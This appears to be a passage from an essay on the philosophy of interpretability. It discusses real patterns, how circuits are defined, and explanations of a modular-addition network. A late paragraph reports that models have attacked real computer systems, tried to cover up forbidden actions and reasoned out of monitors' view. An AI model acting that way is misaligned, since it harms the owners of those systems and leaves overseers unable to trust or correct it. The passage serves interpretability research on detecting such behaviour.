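| On or off for each token | 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 1,024 |
| List of the 40 positions | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| "Fires on month names" | 100 | 8 | 80 | 180 |
| "Fires on month names after a number" | 160 | 1 | 10 | 170 |

Both rules take fewer bits than the list, so both capture a real pattern. Which one is better depends on the purpose. For an exact record, the narrower rule is better because it takes 170 bits and the broader one takes 180. If eight errors are acceptable, the broader rule is better, at 100 bits against 160. Dennett accepts that two observers can find different patterns in the same data, each with its own rate of error, and thinks there may be no further fact about which of them is right.

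A rule can still fail the test. If the 40 firings were scattered at random, the rule would need about as many corrections as there were firings, so it would save nothing over the list.

The test can also be applied to the boundary question, although Dennett did not do so. Describing two attention heads with identical weights as one head of double strength halves the length of the description and adds no error. They are therefore one unit for predicting what the network does, but a description that predicts what happens if someone deletes one of them has to mention both.

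The length of a description depends on the language, so someone who grew up with "grue" could state grue-like rules very briefly. This matters less as the data grow, because translating between two languages adds a fixed number of bits. Over about a million tokens, with the same rates of error, correcting the broader rule would take about 164,000 bits and the narrower one about 20,000, so a difference of a few hundred bits in the wording would not change the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect understanding with compression, but they point out that a zip file is shorter than the original and usually no easier to understand, so a good explanation has to be a compression that people can use.

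### Real patterns in language models

Dennett's idea came up in a 2026 dispute among linguists. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald had argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that language models can teach linguists something about language. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), their reply to the commentaries the journal invited, they call the structures that linguists describe "Real Patterns", which help to explain the behaviour of both brains and language models. On this view, a grammatical category could be real in both even though neurons and transformer weights work very differently.

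Some critics deny that the models have such structures. Bolhuis and colleagues consider the models useless for linguistics because they model the probabilities of word strings, whereas human language comes from a mental system that builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a system can learn hierarchy from strings, and that experiments have found it in models' internal activations. They concede that the models' analyses of sentences are sometimes wrong and do not always generalise as people's do.

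How much these errors matter depends on the standard. Dennett allows a real pattern to have exceptions, but if the claim is that a model contains the same generative system as a person, each exception counts against it. Other commentators, including Philip Resnik, object that matching human behaviour is not evidence about the steps that produce it. A pattern in behaviour can be real without settling which mechanism produces it.

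An older experiment that Futrell and Mahowald discuss shows why the pattern has to be tested against simpler ones. To turn "The dog that can swim is hungry" into a question, English speakers follow a hierarchical rule and move "is", the verb of the main clause. A simpler rule based on word order would move the first auxiliary verb, here "can". The two rules agree on simple sentences, so only sentences like this one can show which rule a network has learned. McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 that recurrent networks learned the word-order rule. Ahuja and colleagues reported in 2025 that a different training objective led models to learn the hierarchical rule from the same data.

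### The argument from success

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that concern the model itself, refer to real entities, trace causes step by step and can be shown to be false, so finding a useful pattern is not enough. They illustrate the requirement of real entities with the claim that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation gives every causal step but fails the requirement because the aether does not exist.

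Researchers cannot directly inspect whether a feature is real, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument that Hilary Putnam made about science. Scientific theories predict new observations very well. This would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth, so they are probably close to it and the things they describe, such as electrons, probably exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument twice:

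1. Trained networks make accurate predictions about new inputs. This would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded to the world, so a network contains an implicit explanation, which consists of its own computations on its own representations.
2. Suppose that a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and that interventions confirm that those activations represent what the explanation claims. This would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the network's own, so the two probably match.

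They also conclude that the network's own explanation is unique. The 85 circuits for XOR in one tiny network are evidence against this, unless stricter tests would rule out all but one.

Another standard objection concerns base rates. Suppose researchers try 1,000 explanations, of which 10 are correct, and a test passes 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the others. About 10 correct and 50 incorrect explanations will pass, so a success is no miracle, and most explanations that pass are incorrect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to a newer version of the argument, by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann, that avoids this fallacy. They also admit that the significance levels researchers use in practice may be much too weak to support their conclusion.

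### Three accounts of one multiplication

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer an example of an explanation that matches the network's own, which makes it possible to test their argument. The network, which Neel Nanda and colleagues described in 2023, adds two numbers on a clock with 113 hours. Like the networks that combine elements of a group, it turns each number into an angle. If w is the angle of one hour, then

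cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

The right-hand side requires multiplication, but a layer of ReLU neurons can only add, rescale and cut off negative values. Nanda and colleagues checked every possible input and found that multiplication described the layer's results well, but they did not explain how the neurons multiplied.

A later hypothesis is that the layer multiplies by computing two squares and subtracting them, since xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4. For example, 0.8 × 0.5 = (1.69 − 0.09) / 4 = 0.4. ReLU neurons can approximate the curve of a square with short straight lines, so the layer could compute both squares this way.

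In 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues proposed something different in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. They found that the layer approximates the area under a curve, using the identity

∫ ReLU(cos(θ + φ))·cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(2θ − γ)

where φ runs over a full circle, 2θ is the angle for a + b and γ is the angle for a candidate answer. The result is highest when the candidate is correct. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area. If a, b and the candidate are all zero, the exact area is about 0.67. Eight evenly spaced neurons give 0.79, twelve give 0.72 and twenty-four give 0.68.

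Yip and colleagues studied a variant of the network with simpler attention, so their account might not fit the original exactly. If it does, the first explanation still predicted the layer's results correctly, because those results do behave like products. The explanation by squares would have predicted them just as well, although nothing in the layer computes a square. Correctly predicting a layer's outputs is therefore evidence about the outputs, not about the entities that an explanation places inside the layer.

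A defender can apply the argument again at a finer level. The account by areas also predicts how each neuron's output weights should depend on its φ, so if that prediction succeeds, the rectangles are probably real. This seems right, but the argument supports only those parts of an explanation that helped make successful predictions. In the early nineteenth century, for example, Augustin Fresnel's theory of light as a wave in the aether correctly implied that there is a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow. Physicists later gave up the aether but kept the wave mathematics, which had produced the prediction.

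### Units as tools

Some interpretability researchers conclude that it is better to treat units as tools. Software testers divide a program's possible inputs into classes that it should handle alike, and test one input from each. This works even if the program has no variable for any of the classes. Similarly, a group of latents could help people test a network case by case without being part of its algorithm. A feature can also stand for a single memorised fact, such as a celebrity's birthday. If the network learned the date by rote, no smaller or more general unit would explain it better.

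"Feature" can mean a memorised item, a class of similar cases or a variable in the network's algorithm. The clearest examples of such variables come from small networks trained on mathematical tasks, but even there the first description can be incomplete, as the clock network shows.

Critics also doubt that features are the basic elements from which large networks compute. If a model understands "dog" because a dog feature is active, one still has to explain how the rest of the model understands that feature. The feature gets its meaning from what later layers do with it, so the explanation has to start with its function. Similarly, in an older example from Dennett, a programmer remarked that a chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was true and useful for predicting the program's moves, but the tendency came from many parts working together. In Dennett's terms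 this is a real pattern, but a researcher would not find a unit that contained the rule.

Two leading research teams have moved towards practical aims. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and judging its progress by experiment. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team's main long-term aim had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year it had shifted towards research that could help safety work now or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models' cognition at several levels of abstraction.

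Lindsey's reasons for the change of aims include models' growing ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor by reading what they write, and the need to investigate cases in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These reasons concern urgency and are not evidence that a full decomposition is impossible. Cammarata argued only weeks earlier that a network's own mechanisms are its "legible building blocks". But the change of aims does affect which units are worth finding. To detect that a model is hiding something, a researcher needs a signal that reliably differs between honest and dishonest answers, and that signal need not correspond to any component.

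### Relative but not arbitrary

Units can depend on the question asked without being a matter of taste, just as the nearest town depends on where one is standing but is a matter of fact once the location is fixed. People choose whether to compare "Mary" with "John" or with "the", but after that choice the invented figures determine which parts belong to the circuit. Leaving out A would be a mistake under either comparison.

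To fix the question about a network, one has to specify at least:

- the behaviour and the inputs on which it occurs
- the alternative with which one compares it
- what replaces a part during ablation
- how much error is acceptable
- which changes the explanation should predict, such as new inputs, a deleted head or further training

Even a fully specified question may have more than one answer, since many circuits passed the same test in the XOR network. If a unit fires at random, no rule can predict when it will fire, however the question is specified. A question may therefore have one best division into units, several or none, and researchers have to find out which for each question.

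This defence works only if the researcher chooses the question first. Someone who has already found a circuit of A and B can search for a measure on which it does well and then report that measure as the question, which makes the boundary arbitrary. Writing the question down in advance prevents this. Repeating the search with a second question, also chosen in advance, helps show which parts remain. A would appear in both circuits, which is some evidence that it plays a more general role than B or C.
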